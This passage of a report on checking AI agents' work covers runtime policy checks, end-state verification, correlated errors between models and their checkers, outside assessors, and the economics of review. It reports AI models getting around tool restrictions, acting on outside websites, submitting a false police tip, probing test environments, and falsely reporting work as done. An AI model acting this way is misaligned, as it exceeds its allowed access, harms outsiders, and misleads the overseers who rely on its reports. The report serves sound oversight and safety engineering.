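| Without the list of known malicious instructions | 3 of 4 |
| Restrictions on file locations only | 0 of 4 |

The finding that constraints alone detect 75% of attacks comes from the middle row. The test used only four attacks, all designed by the people who built the defence, so the figure is not an estimate of how AEGIS would do against a real attacker. The bottom row is more useful to a developer because it shows that a policy that only lists permitted folders, probably the easiest kind to write, detected none of the attacks.

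AEGIS raised no false alarms over 42 legitimate actions, which is encouraging. But if the actions are treated as independent, this result is also consistent with an underlying false-alarm rate of up to about 7%. At that rate, an agent taking 1,000 legitimate steps a day would set off about 70 false alarms daily.

AEGIS detects a violation after it has begun. The typical delay was half a second, because the attacks started midway through the one-second reporting interval, and by then the agents had sent out between 50 and 519 bytes. That is a negligible part of a large genetic dataset, but 50 bytes can easily hold a password. Reporting every tenth of a second cut the delay to about 50 milliseconds and raised the verifier's processor use only from 0.04% to 0.44%. No interval eliminates the delay, so an irreversible action needs a gate like Praxa's, which holds the action until the check is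 complete.

### Blocking actions that no rule anticipated

Fixed rules can't list every bad action in advance, so a developer can add a classifier, a model trained to recognise suspicious behaviour, to check each action before it runs. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (31 August 2026) describes one the company introduced after the cybersecurity incidents it disclosed in July. It looks for a model that is aggressively probing its test environment, trying to escape from it, or unexpectedly gaining internet access. When it flags an attempt, it blocks the tool call, ends the task and alerts a person.

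A classifier can recognise behaviour that no rule covers, but it can also miss things, and each false alarm ends a task that may have been going well. A fixed rule gives the same answer every time. It makes sense to use fixed rules for whatever the developer can specify, such as which database the agent may write to, and a classifier for the rest.

Anthropic conceded that before the incidents it had monitored some high-risk evaluations in real time but had generally run automated reviews on only a sample of transcripts afterwards. Sampling can estimate how often a common problem occurs, but it is a poor way to find a rare one. If only one transcript contains a harmful action, a developer that reviews a random 5% of its transcripts has a 5% chance of reviewing that one.

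### Why a permitted action can still be wrong

A policy limits the kinds of action an agent may take, but a permitted action can still have the wrong content. For example, an agent with permission to update salaries might give one employee's raise to another. The correct and mistaken updates would use the same system call, database, tool and amount of data, so no constraint in an AEGIS profile would distinguish them.

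The profile may also leave out a resource or set a boundary too loosely, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that whatever the agent does in that gap doesn't count as a violation. They recommend that people review the profiles where security matters most, including those drafted by a language model. A policy that lists allowed actions is usually safer than one that lists forbidden actions, because people complain when a missing entry blocks legitimate work, whereas a harmful action missing from a list of forbidden ones goes through unnoticed.

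Whether an action is safe can also depend on when it happens. An agent may have permission to restart a server, and doing so at three in the morning may be routine, but restarting it while payroll is running could leave half the staff unpaid. The policy could restrict when the agent can restart the server, but only if someone anticipated the problem.

### Checking the end state

A check afterwards compares what the agent was supposed to change with the actual state of the system. Praxa keeps the stages of an action separate, so that nobody mistakes a request for a result:

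proposed → refused, or allowed → sent → verified, failed or uncertain

Creadore counts an action as verified only when there is evidence from a source that does not just repeat the model's claim or the service's reply. When a payment service replies "accepted", it confirms only that it received the request. Saltzer and colleagues identified the same weakness in ARPANET's delivery confirmations. Verifying the payment requires checking the account separately.

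The "uncertain" state is for cases such as a connection that drops just after the agent has sent a payment. If the software treats the payment as failed and tries again, it may pay twice, but if it treats the payment as complete, the supplier may get nothing. Praxa marks the payment as uncertain until it can read the account. It also gives each action that changes something its own identifier, so that a service can recognise a repeated request and avoid carrying it out twice.

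Where to check depends on the action. For a database change, a separate program can query the database through its own read-only account. For new code, it can look for the change in the repository and check which version the live server is running. The version check would have exposed the false "deployed and healthy" report in Yang and colleagues' study.

An end-state check finds only the effects that someone thought to look for. If an agent updates every customer's address correctly but also sends the list to a stranger, a check of the database will find nothing wrong. A record of everything the agent sent out might reveal the leak, and a network restriction might have prevented it. End-state checks are also hard to do across organisations, because a developer can usually read its own database but not a message recipient's inbox. Actions that reach outsiders are therefore harder to verify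 as well as harder to undo, which is another reason to check them beforehand.

The evidence for Praxa itself is thin. Creadore reports that it passed all 1,027 of its unit tests, but these only show that the software does what its tests require. In a small trial on computer tasks, an agent passed 17 of 36 attempts with an added reliability layer, which planned, checked its work and recovered from errors, and the same number without it. The agent with the layer used about 37% more input tokens and 51% more output tokens, the units of text that a model processes.

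That result counts more against asking a model to check itself than against reading the end state. The agent and its verifier both used GPT-4.1 mini, an old and small model, and the tasks did not involve outside services that might falsely report success. Creadore has designed a larger study that includes false reports of success but had not run it when the paper appeared. For now, the case for end-state checks rests on the reasoning behind them and on how often agents' reports turn out to be wrong.

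### An example: moving customer records

Suppose a company asks an agent to move 200,000 customer records from an old database to a new one, in 200 batches of 1,000. The copying takes three hours. In this invented example, the company checks the work at six points:

1. *The policy, written before the agent starts (30 minutes).* The agent may read the old database but not change it, and may write only to the new one. It can't contact any other service or run for more than five hours. This would stop a hijacked agent from sending records elsewhere, and a careless one from deleting the originals.
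2. *A trial with 1,000 records on a copy of the new system (20 minutes).* The copy captures outgoing email without delivering it. The trial shows that the new system sends a welcome message whenever somebody adds a customer. The policy permits every one of those additions, so without the trial, 200,000 existing customers would have received the message. An engineer turns the feature off.
3. *The gate on each step (a few seconds in total).* During the real run, the agent mistakes the billing database for the new customer database and tries to write to it. The gate refuses, and the agent has to correct the address.
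4. *The end-state comparison (15 minutes).* The agent reports that it has copied 200,000 records, and the new database does contain 200,000. But a separate program that compares customer numbers finds that one batch is there twice and another is missing. The connection had dropped after the agent sent a batch, and the agent sent it again. A simple count would have missed this because the two errors cancel out.
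5. *Approval to switch over (up to an hour).* Once the agent has repaired the batches and the comparison succeeds, a person reads the results and directs the company's applications to the new database. The agent has no permission to do this, so it can't put a half-finished copy into use.
6. *A 30-day wait before deleting the old database (no delay for customers).* The company pays for storage and has to keep protecting a second copy of personal data. In return, it can still repair mistakes that every earlier check missed.

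The checks add about two hours to a three-hour job, and nearly half of the added time is spent waiting for a person. Most companies would probably accept that for a one-time job. For a nightly transfer, they could reuse the policy and the comparison program, which would cut the added time to a few minutes.

The comparison could still miss an error. Suppose the old system left a field blank when a customer had refused marketing email, and the new system treats a blank as consent. The comparison finds a blank in both databases and reports a match. The company may discover the mistake only when customers complain about the first mailing. Because it kept the old database, it can correct the records, but the emails have already gone out. Only someone who knew what the blank meant could have found the error beforehand.

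If customers can change their details during the move, a new address entered halfway through would appear as an error in the comparison. The company therefore has to pause changes or compare both databases as they stood at the same moment.

### Anthropic's review of unintended actions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (9 October 2026) describes cases in which Claude models acted on other people's websites without such checks. The models ran commands on an outside server, submitted sensitive forms, reached data behind a fee or an access token, and got around limits on a tool for fetching web pages. Some of the sites belonged to US federal, state or local government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal and the behaviour much less severe than in the earlier cybersecurity incidents.

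Anthropic made these findings about its own models. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic cuts web access in all internal tests after 4 Claude workarounds*, points out that the company did not give the number of incidents or of transcripts it had reviewed. Without those figures, readers cannot calculate from the report how often Claude does this.

Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it works around a restriction instead of stopping. Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip on a Philadelphia unsolved homicide case* (2026) describes a case in which a model submitted forms on a government website when it should have stopped first. A check outside the model could have blocked the submission even though the model didn't stop.

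The false tip to the Philadelphia police was a different kind of failure, because no restriction blocked it. On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips. The model wrote that it might have information and that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website gave no description of the killer.

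Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive. These prohibitions were sensible, but they "did not rule out form submissions", according to the company's report, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026). Someone writing rules for random web pages would be unlikely to think of a murder inquiry, so the rule should have covered all submissions and made exceptions for safe ones.

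The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it, so it did not mislead an investigation. This was lucky for Anthropic, which had no control over the spam filter. Because the tip was filtered out, the police also had no reason to notice it. They learned of it when Anthropic notified them on 7 October (CBS News, *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip" from Anthropic AI*, 2026), 81 days after the model sent it, though Bot Mutiny gives the delay as two months. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

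### What would have shortened the delay

A gate that held every form submission to a live website would have prevented the tip. Anthropic could also have given the model saved copies of web pages with forms that did not send anything. Either measure would have made the exercise somewhat less realistic, but the model did not need to contact a real police department to practise filling in a form.

If the developer wanted some submissions to go through, the harness could have logged the address and text of each one. A person or another model could have read the log every evening. A murder tip submitted during a test would have stood out at once, and Anthropic could have told the police the next day. Reading the log is much less work than reading whole transcripts, because most of what an agent does on a web page is reading and clicking.

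The classifier that Anthropic announced in August might not have helped even if it had been running in July, because it looks for escapes and unexpected internet access, and this model was supposed to have internet access. A suitable classifier would have had to check whether the agent was about to send something to a real person or organisation, and whether the content was true.

Anthropic instead found most of the cases through a review of old transcripts that began in July. Rijo reports that the review first concentrated on cybersecurity tests, where internet access was meant to be off, and on incidents as serious as those already disclosed. It looked for milder cases, in tests where access was deliberate, only later. By September, Anthropic had scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. The search reportedly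 found no further incidents of similar or worse severity, but this is little evidence about false tips because the search wasn't looking for them. It was reasonable to look for the worst cases first, but Anthropic could have checked a daily list of submissions without waiting for the review to reach milder cases.

The developer also needs a deadline for telling the people affected, counted from the day it finds the problem. Better detection does little to help a police department if the company finishes its report before telling the department what it found.

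Anthropic has since turned off live internet access in all its internal evaluations until it confirms that its monitoring reliably catches such behaviour. Rijo reports that the new tools blocked every case in the October report. That test was necessary but easy, because Anthropic already knew about those cases. A harder test would have people who did not build the tools invent new unwanted actions and run them against dummy websites, then measure how many get through and how long the tools take to alert a person to the rest.

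## Choosing a checker that does not share the model's errors

Suppose the model that corrected the payroll program misread the overtime rule. If the developer asks a second copy of the model to review the code, the copy may misread the rule in the same way and approve the code. A producer and its checker have *correlated errors* when they tend to make mistakes on the same cases. This can also happen when the checker is another company's model or a human expert, so a separate checker is not always independent.

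### Three kinds of independence

Spacecraft engineers faced this problem long before AI developers did. At NASA, people outside a project examine its most important software, a practice called independent verification and validation. NASA's *IV&V Overview* takes its definition of independence from IEEE, the engineering association whose standard 1012 covers this work:

- *Technical independence*: the checkers use their own expertise to assess the work, independently of the people who built it.
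- *Managerial independence*: a separate organisation is responsible for the checks and decides what to examine, by which methods and when.
- *Financial independence*: the money for the checks is under the control of an organisation other than the one doing the building.

A checker can have technical, managerial or financial independence without having all three. A rival company's model may have some technical independence, but the check has no managerial independence if the team that wants to launch a product chooses which outputs the rival model checks. A highly skilled safety team inside the developer may still report to the executive whose launch it could delay. An outside firm that earns most of its income from the developer is not financially independent, even if its contract allows it to speak frankly.

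Control of the budget matters because checks are easy to cut. The US National Academies, in a 1993 review of Space Shuttle software, advised widening independent checks when changes are large and deadlines critical, but warned that tight deadlines and budgets can push managers to narrow them instead. NASA's rule *SWE-141* removes some of managers' discretion by making the checks compulsory for its top category of projects and for certain others. NASA also reports that problems surfaced well into the operation of the Shuttle and the International Space Station, even though its best engineers had worked on both. The agency is defending its own programme here, but the claim is plausible because people who have worked on a system for years tend to share the assumptions built into it.

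Technical independence matters most for routine outputs such as code changes, because few people at the developer gain from approving faulty code. The other two kinds matter more when the developer has a stake in the answer, such as when it decides whether a new model is safe to release.

### How shared errors get through

Suppose a model errs on 10% of cases and its checker misses 20% of errors. If the checker is equally likely to miss any error, 2% of cases end up wrong and approved (0.10 × 0.20 = 0.02). Now suppose half of the model's errors come from misunderstandings that the checker always shares. The checker misses all of those errors (5% of cases) and 20% of the others (1% of cases), so 6% of cases end up wrong and approved, three times as many as before.

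Repeating the check helps much less when errors are shared:

| Number of checks | Wrong cases approved, no shared errors | Wrong cases approved, half of errors shared |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 10% |
| One | 2% | 6% |
| Two | 0.4% | 5.2% |
| Three | 0.08% | 5.04% |

A developer could easily overestimate such a checker by testing it on errors planted in good work. The developer might well measure a miss rate of 20% when the checker would miss 60% of the model's real errors, because the planted errors would not come from the model's own misunderstandings. The developer therefore needs to test the checker on real mistakes by the model that were discovered in some other way, such as through a customer's complaint.

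### Separately written programs that failed together

The classic evidence on shared errors concerns human programmers. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested a method that aircraft and railway engineers were already using, running separately written programs side by side and comparing their answers.

Twenty-seven students at two universities each wrote their own version of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The researchers told them not to discuss it and accepted each program only after it passed 200 random tests. They then ran all 27 programs on a million further cases. Six never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, when about 126 would be expected if their failures were independent.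 In two cases, eight programs failed.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. For example, four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which works in exact arithmetic but not at the limited precision the program used. The common faults the researchers had analysed all involved students from both universities, so a shared teacher doesn't explain the overlap.

One possible explanation Knight and Leveson offer is that compilers and tests catch the slips only one person makes and leave the mistakes many people make. If so, checking is hardest to do well after a long series of tests, because the errors that remain are disproportionately the shared ones.

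Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI. They combined five agent tools, 23 models and three programming languages, and 48 of the 69 combinations produced a program that passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed in 429 of a million cases, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many of the failures had the same cause. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and agents from several companies used the circle that passes through all three points. When the points are almost in a line, that circle is far larger than the smallest one that contains them.

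### Language models that make the same mistakes

Two accurate models agree often because both are right, so researchers who study shared errors look at the questions that both get wrong. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined such questions for 71 models, using a set of 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with the third of the time expected if they had picked at random among the three wrong answers. More accurate models shared more of their errors, even when different companies had built them. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found the same trend using a measure that also accounts for the probability each model gives to each answer.

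Random guessing is a low baseline for comparison, because even unrelated models would tend to pick the more plausible wrong answers. This makes little difference to a developer, since a checker that makes the same mistake as the model will approve the wrong answer.

Newer models show the same problem. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, had GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 judge which of two answers was better. The models were 91–93% accurate, but the correlation between their errors averaged 0.56, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means that they always err on the same cases. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have. Models from different companies shared about as many errors as models from the same company.

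Hossain and colleagues convert this correlation into an effective number of judges:

n_eff = n ÷ (1 + (n − 1) × ρ)

Here n is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation between their errors. For the three leading models the result is 3 ÷ (1 + 2 × 0.56), or about 1.4, so three matching verdicts provide little more statistical information than one. Ten judges built from small open-weight models had a correlation of about 0.21 and counted as 3.5 independent judges. The formula measures how much information the votes contain, not how often the majority is right. Some of the correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark, because judges that correctly rejected a faulty answer key would all be marked wrong.

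A majority vote can't correct an error that most of the models share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that answered a question incorrectly chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, while the best single model scored 90.5%, even though for 98.4% of the questions at least one of the 15 had the right answer.

### Models judging their own work

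Models are especially poor at catching their own mistakes. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, each in a fresh session and without being told which model had produced the answer. The analysis accounted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were. All six judges still accepted their own errors more readily than other models', with odds 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. At those ratios, a judge that accepts 20% of another model's wrong answers would accept between 37% and 68% of its own.

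Kim and colleagues point out that a judge marks a wrong answer as correct if it would have given the same answer itself. A model can therefore favour its own answers without recognising its own writing, and can also favour models that resemble it. In Goel and colleagues' experiment, a Qwen model with 72 billion parameters rated a much smaller Qwen model 71% correct and a Llama model 67% correct, although the Llama model was more accurate.

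Developers cannot reliably predict an AI judge's bias from the company that built it. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) found that, relative to human votes, Claude Opus 5.5 and Sonnet 5.5 favoured Anthropic's systems over other companies', but Claude Haiku 4.5 marked Anthropic's systems down. A developer therefore has to test each judge separately against human verdicts.

A checker can also adopt an error by reading what the model says about its work, as Anthropic's monitors did when they read Mythos 5's reasoning. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) mentions a small pilot in which AI reviewers that could see earlier conclusions only confirmed them. The pilot is weak evidence that the confident summaries agents often put at the end of their reports would have the same effect, but developers can take a simple precaution by giving the checker the work and the requirements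 and withholding the model's own verdict until the checker has recorded one.

### Comparing the available checkers

A developer has five main kinds of checker to choose from:

| Checker | Cost of a check | Errors it is likely to share with the model |
|---|---|---|
| The same model, asked again | Very low | Most of them, even in a fresh session |
| A different model | Low | Many, especially if both models are strong |
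| A deterministic tool, such as a test suite or proof checker | Low to run, sometimes high to build | Few, unless the model wrote the tool or its specification |
| The developer's own staff | High | Fewer, but staff may share the company's assumptions and deadlines |
| An outside body | Highest, since it also needs secure access | Fewest, if it chooses its own methods and evidence |

Song compared the two cheapest options. Claude Opus 4.6 had generated 30 pieces of work, including code, tutorials and presentation scripts, which contained 150 planted errors. Two reviews by fresh sessions of Opus found 42.7% of the errors, while one review by Opus and one by GPT-5.4 found 56.7%. Two reviews by GPT-5.4 did not do significantly worse than the mixed pair, so the gain may have come from using a better reviewer rather than a different one. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a small and inexpensive model, did no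 better than Opus reviewing its own work. Because the errors were planted, the experiment provides little evidence about the mistakes Opus would make by itself.

Hossain and colleagues found a similar trade-off between a checker's accuracy and how much its errors differ from the model's. The errors of weak open-weight models had almost no correlation with those of the leading models (0.07), but the weak models were right only about two-thirds of the time. On a general benchmark, a mixed panel of eleven strong and weak judges scored 91.5%, below the 93.3% of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 voting together. On a safety benchmark, where the leading models were less accurate, the mixed panel scored higher, 71.3% to 68.0%.

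A deterministic tool shares the model's errors only through its inputs. If the model that misread the overtime rule also wrote the tests, the tests would contain the same wrong wage. Separate agents wrote the paired checkers in Philipp's verification farm, but even those checkers depended on a common specification. Tools are also harder to hijack. A hidden instruction that takes over one copy of a model may take over a second copy that reads the same file, but a program that compares wages with contracts doesn't follow instructions in its data.

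Before paying for repeated checks, a developer can test whether they would help. *Partially Correlated Verifier Cascades in LLM Harnesses* (2026) proposes running the checker twice on outputs known to be wrong. Suppose the checker misses 20 out of 100 the first time. If it misses only about four of those 20 on the second run, repeating the check is a cheap way to catch more errors. If it misses 18 of them again, the money would be better spent on a different kind of checker.

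### The transcripts that an AI search missed

A checker can also fail by never looking at the relevant material. In July 2026, Anthropic scanned about 141,000 transcripts from cybersecurity tests in which it believed Claude could have reached the internet. It relied on an AI agent for the search because there were so many transcripts and it wanted to disclose any incidents quickly. The search missed a set of transcripts from other tests that also had internet access. Anthropic found them in August while gathering transcripts to share with METR, an independent evaluator, and discovered a fourth incident among them. That incident happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6.

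Anthropic found the gap in its first search only because METR's involvement led it to collect the records again for a different purpose. The original mistake need not have been one of judgement, since even a perfect reviewer can't find fault with a transcript it never receives. A developer can guard against such omissions by comparing the list of transcripts searched with a separate record of every test, such as the logs of the machines that ran the tests.

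Anthropic's later, much larger scan found all four incidents again, which is some evidence that it worked. But the scan also relied on Claude, so it could have missed any kind of misconduct that Claude tends to excuse.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic then signed an agreement for METR to investigate the four incidents, initially for eight weeks, and allowed its employees to share confidential information. A broader arrangement followed on 15 October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access" and said that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six people received company equipment and workspace. Anthropic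 can't veto their conclusions but can require redactions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. METR could publish its highest-level conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other AI developers move faster. METR had the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted evidence. Readers therefore know where evidence is missing, but they have to trust METR's interpretation of it.

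OpenAI announced its own pilot on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four assessors are METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the methods meant to align or control them. The team's access is limited to an agreed scope, and it may publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's alignment tests.

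OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside researchers "employee level" access, but NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) found the pilot much more restrictive. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the pilot fell short of Altman's promise.

These bodies have strong technical independence but weaker managerial independence, because the companies control access and can redact what the public reads. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* states that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments, though companies have given it access to models and free tokens. SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is not a meaningful check, because it has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw its access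 at will. Gyges also quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies.

METR has nevertheless criticised Anthropic in public. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* examined Anthropic's claim, in a February 2026 risk report, that its models posed very little risk of a catastrophe through automated research. METR agreed with the conclusion but judged the report's evidence inadequate, and relied partly on its own tests instead. An internal reviewer who agreed with the conclusion might well have let the weak argument pass. This doesn't answer Gyges's point about access, since it is still unclear what would happen if METR reached a conclusion that Anthropic badly wanted to avoid. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) concedes that such assessments may achieve little if evaluators lack access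 or resources, or if the company gives their findings little weight in its decisions.

Outside assessors also can't replace the developer's everyday checks. They examine models and the developer's claims about them, so an assessor such as METR would not catch a wrong overtime rule in a payroll program.

### When a partly correlated checker is worth having

A checker that shares some of the model's errors can still be useful. In the example above, a checker that shared half of them cut the proportion of wrong cases from 10% to 6%. Knight and Leveson found that separately written programs may be less reliable together than theory predicts, but they noted that this does not show that using several is useless.

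Ron and colleagues measured the benefit by taking a majority vote within every possible group of three from their 48 programs. The average number of failures in a million cases fell from 387 for a single program to 131 for a group. More than half of the single-program average came from one very bad program, which the other two members of its group could outvote. The worst groups still failed 419 times, because a vote can't help when two of the three programs are wrong.

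A checker whose errors are partly correlated with the model's is worth having if it catches errors that the other checks miss, and if the developer relies on it only as far as its measured performance justifies. Suppose human review leaves 3% of outputs wrong. A developer that assumed the errors were independent would expect the AI checker in the example to leave 2% wrong, and might drop the human review to save money. But 6% would actually be wrong. If the developer kept the human review and added the AI checker, errors should fall, as long as the reviewers didn't become careless because a machine had already approved the work.

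Hossain and colleagues recommend measuring shared mistakes on a small set of cases with trusted answers. A second checker's disagreement may also be more informative than its agreement. In *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, a second judge disagreed with most of the wrong conclusions reached by a judge that matched human opinion poorly. But the two judges closest to human opinion agreed on the one conclusion that both got wrong. A developer can therefore use disagreement between two models to decide which outputs a person should examine, but should not treat their agreement as proof that the rest are correct.

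## Working out whether a check is worth its cost

A developer with a good checker still has to decide which outputs to use it on. A trial run of a new payroll program is clearly worth the trouble, but having a lawyer approve every chart title is not. For the cases in between, the developer can compare the cost of a check with the losses it is likely to prevent.

### The break-even error rate

Suppose a developer is deciding whether a programmer should review a code change that its model wrote. The decision depends on six numbers:

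- p, the error rate: the chance that the change is wrong;
- d, the detection rate: the chance that the review catches an error if there is one;
- L, the loss from accepting a wrong change, beyond what it would have cost to repair the change after a review caught it;
- c, the cost of the review;
- f, the false-alarm rate: the chance that the review rejects a correct change;
- r, the cost of a false alarm, mostly time spent looking for an error that isn't there.

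Without a review, the expected loss is p × L. The review prevents a share d of that loss. It costs c every time, plus r whenever it rejects a correct change, which happens with probability (1 − p) × f. The review is therefore worthwhile when

p × d × L > c + (1 − p) × f × r

Solving for p gives the *break-even error rate*, above which a check saves more than it costs:

break-even error rate = (c + f × r) ÷ (d × L + f × r)

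In an invented example, a review costs $60, catches 80% of errors and rejects 10% of correct changes, wasting $50 each time. If accepting an error costs $2,000, the break-even rate is 65 ÷ 1,605, or about 4%. The stakes move this figure a great deal:

| Loss from an accepted error | Break-even error rate |
|---|---|
| $50 | None: the review never pays |
| $200 | 39% |
| $2,000 | 4% |
| $20,000 | 0.4% |
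| $200,000 | 0.04% |

If a wrong change would lose less than $75, the review costs more than it saves, even if every change is wrong. At a loss of $200, the break-even rate is close to 37%, the share of coding agents' reports in which Yang and colleagues found an unfaithful claim, so checking reports would roughly pay for itself even with that little at stake.

*Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) derives a nearly identical rule for software that reads figures from financial documents. It replaces the detection rate with the error rate that remains after review, which includes mistakes the reviewer introduces. Review is worth its cost when the original error rate exceeds that remaining rate plus c ÷ L. If 1% of figures are still wrong after review, a $60 review that could prevent a $2,000 loss again breaks even at an original error rate of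 4% (1% + 3%). Because this break-even rate depends on the size of the loss, no single confidence threshold suits every output. For example, a system that sends a person everything below 95% confidence treats a wrong fax number and a wrong account number as equally costly.

The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. *Acceptance Sampling In The Age Of Low PPM Defectives* (2017), a post on Michel Baudin's blog, points out that in manufacturing it is mostly damage to the company's reputation, which is difficult to price. A developer can often avoid estimating the loss exactly by solving the formula for the break-even value of L. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, the $60 review is worth its cost whenever an accepted error costs more than about $800. People who can't agree on an exact loss may easily agree that it is above $800.

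Even a worthwhile check can take so long that the model is not worth using. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) uses figures from GDPval, OpenAI's benchmark of professional tasks, in which an expert needed 404 minutes to do a task and 109 minutes to review a model's attempt. If an expert reviews every attempt, even an instant and perfect model could make the work at most 3.7 times as fast. When a review takes almost as long as the task, the developer may do better to give the task to a person.

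### Deming's rule: inspect everything or nothing

Factories faced the same choice over parts from their suppliers. W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician whose teaching shaped quality control in Japanese industry, gave a rule for it in *Out of the Crisis* (1986). SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) summarises the rule as a ratio, the cost of inspecting one part divided by the cost of repairing a finished product that contains a bad one. If the share of bad parts is above that ratio, the factory should inspect every part, and if it is below, the factory should inspect none. This is the break-even formula for a check that catches every error and raises no false alarms.

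In one of Deming's examples, a television maker tested every integrated circuit at $0.30 each. Repairing a television with a bad circuit cost $30, so the break-even rate was 1%, but only 0.015% of the circuits were bad. The tests wasted nearly $18 on each television, which had 60 circuits. In another example, a department store could check a transaction for $0.25, and correcting a mistake later cost $500, so the break-even rate was 0.05%. Mistakes occurred in 0.1% of transactions, so the store should have checked all of them. That error rate was only a tenth of the television maker's break-even rate, but checking was worthwhile because a missed mistake cost the store 2,000 times as much as a check.

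The rule is to check either every output or none, because the costs and savings both rise in proportion to the number of checks. If checking one output saves $10 on average, checking half of them saves half as much as checking them all. When the developer already knows the error rate, checking only a sample never has the lowest expected cost.

Deming's rule assumes that the factory tests the finished product before it leaves, so a manufacturer that skips the earlier inspection pays to repair a defect before it reaches a customer. Many model outputs never go through a later test, and for those L has to include the consequences of people using them.

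The rule also depends on a stable, known error rate. Suppose a model errs on 2% of its work in most weeks and on 12% in one week out of ten. The average is 3%, below the 4% break-even rate in the example, so under the rule, no changes would be reviewed, although every change in the bad weeks should be. Deming (1975), in *On Some Statistical Aids Toward Economic Production*, wrote that a manufacturer "can make no rational prediction" about products and costs until its processes are in statistical control, meaning that they vary only at random around a steady level. Factories had to achieve this by finding and removing the causes of unusual variation one at a time.

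Papadakis, a quality engineer, examined several manufacturing cases in 1985 and found that following Deming's inspection rule had saved money. Deming's aim was to improve a process until full inspection could stop, but in several of the cases it was still needed after a long time and continued indefinitely. A developer should allow for the possibility that its model's work will also need full checking indefinitely.

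### How much effort to put into a check

A reviewer can spend five minutes or an hour on a change, but the formula assumes a fixed amount of effort. In *Delegation and Verification under AI*, Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026) model a worker who can do a task by hand or delegate it to an AI and choose how much effort to put into checking the result. If the worker finds an error, they redo the task by hand.

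More effort catches more errors, with diminishing returns. In the paper's default example, the chance of catching an error is 1 − 1 ÷ (1 + 2αs), where s is effort and α is the worker's checking ability, both from 0 to 1. A worker with an ability of 0.5 catches 33% of errors at half effort and 50% at full effort. In the general model, each extra unit of effort can also cost more than the last, because early checks find the obvious errors and later ones may require recalculating everything. In the default example, the cost equals s.

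The worker checks only if the first bit of effort is worth making. With the default values, success is worth 14 points more to the worker than failure, and redoing a task succeeds 75% of the time. If redoing it costs 2.5 points, catching an error is worth 14 × 0.75 − 2.5 = 8 points. Some checking is then worthwhile when

α > 1 ÷ (2 × AI error rate × 8)

If the AI is 65% accurate, its error rate is 0.35 and the threshold is about 0.18, so most workers check. At 95% accuracy, the same effort finds only a seventh as many errors. The threshold therefore rises to 1.25, above the top of the ability scale, and nobody checks. Even the most able worker stops checking once the AI is about 94% accurate.

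The model also predicts abrupt changes in behaviour. A slight improvement in the AI can switch a worker from doing every task by hand to delegating every task, because if delegating one is worthwhile, so is delegating the rest. Workers who already delegate normally increase their checking effort gradually from zero as their own ability improves. Their effort jumps only in variants of the model where a little checking achieves almost nothing. A trial payroll run is like this, because an engineer may need an hour to set it up before it can reveal any errors, so ten minutes of work would be wasted.

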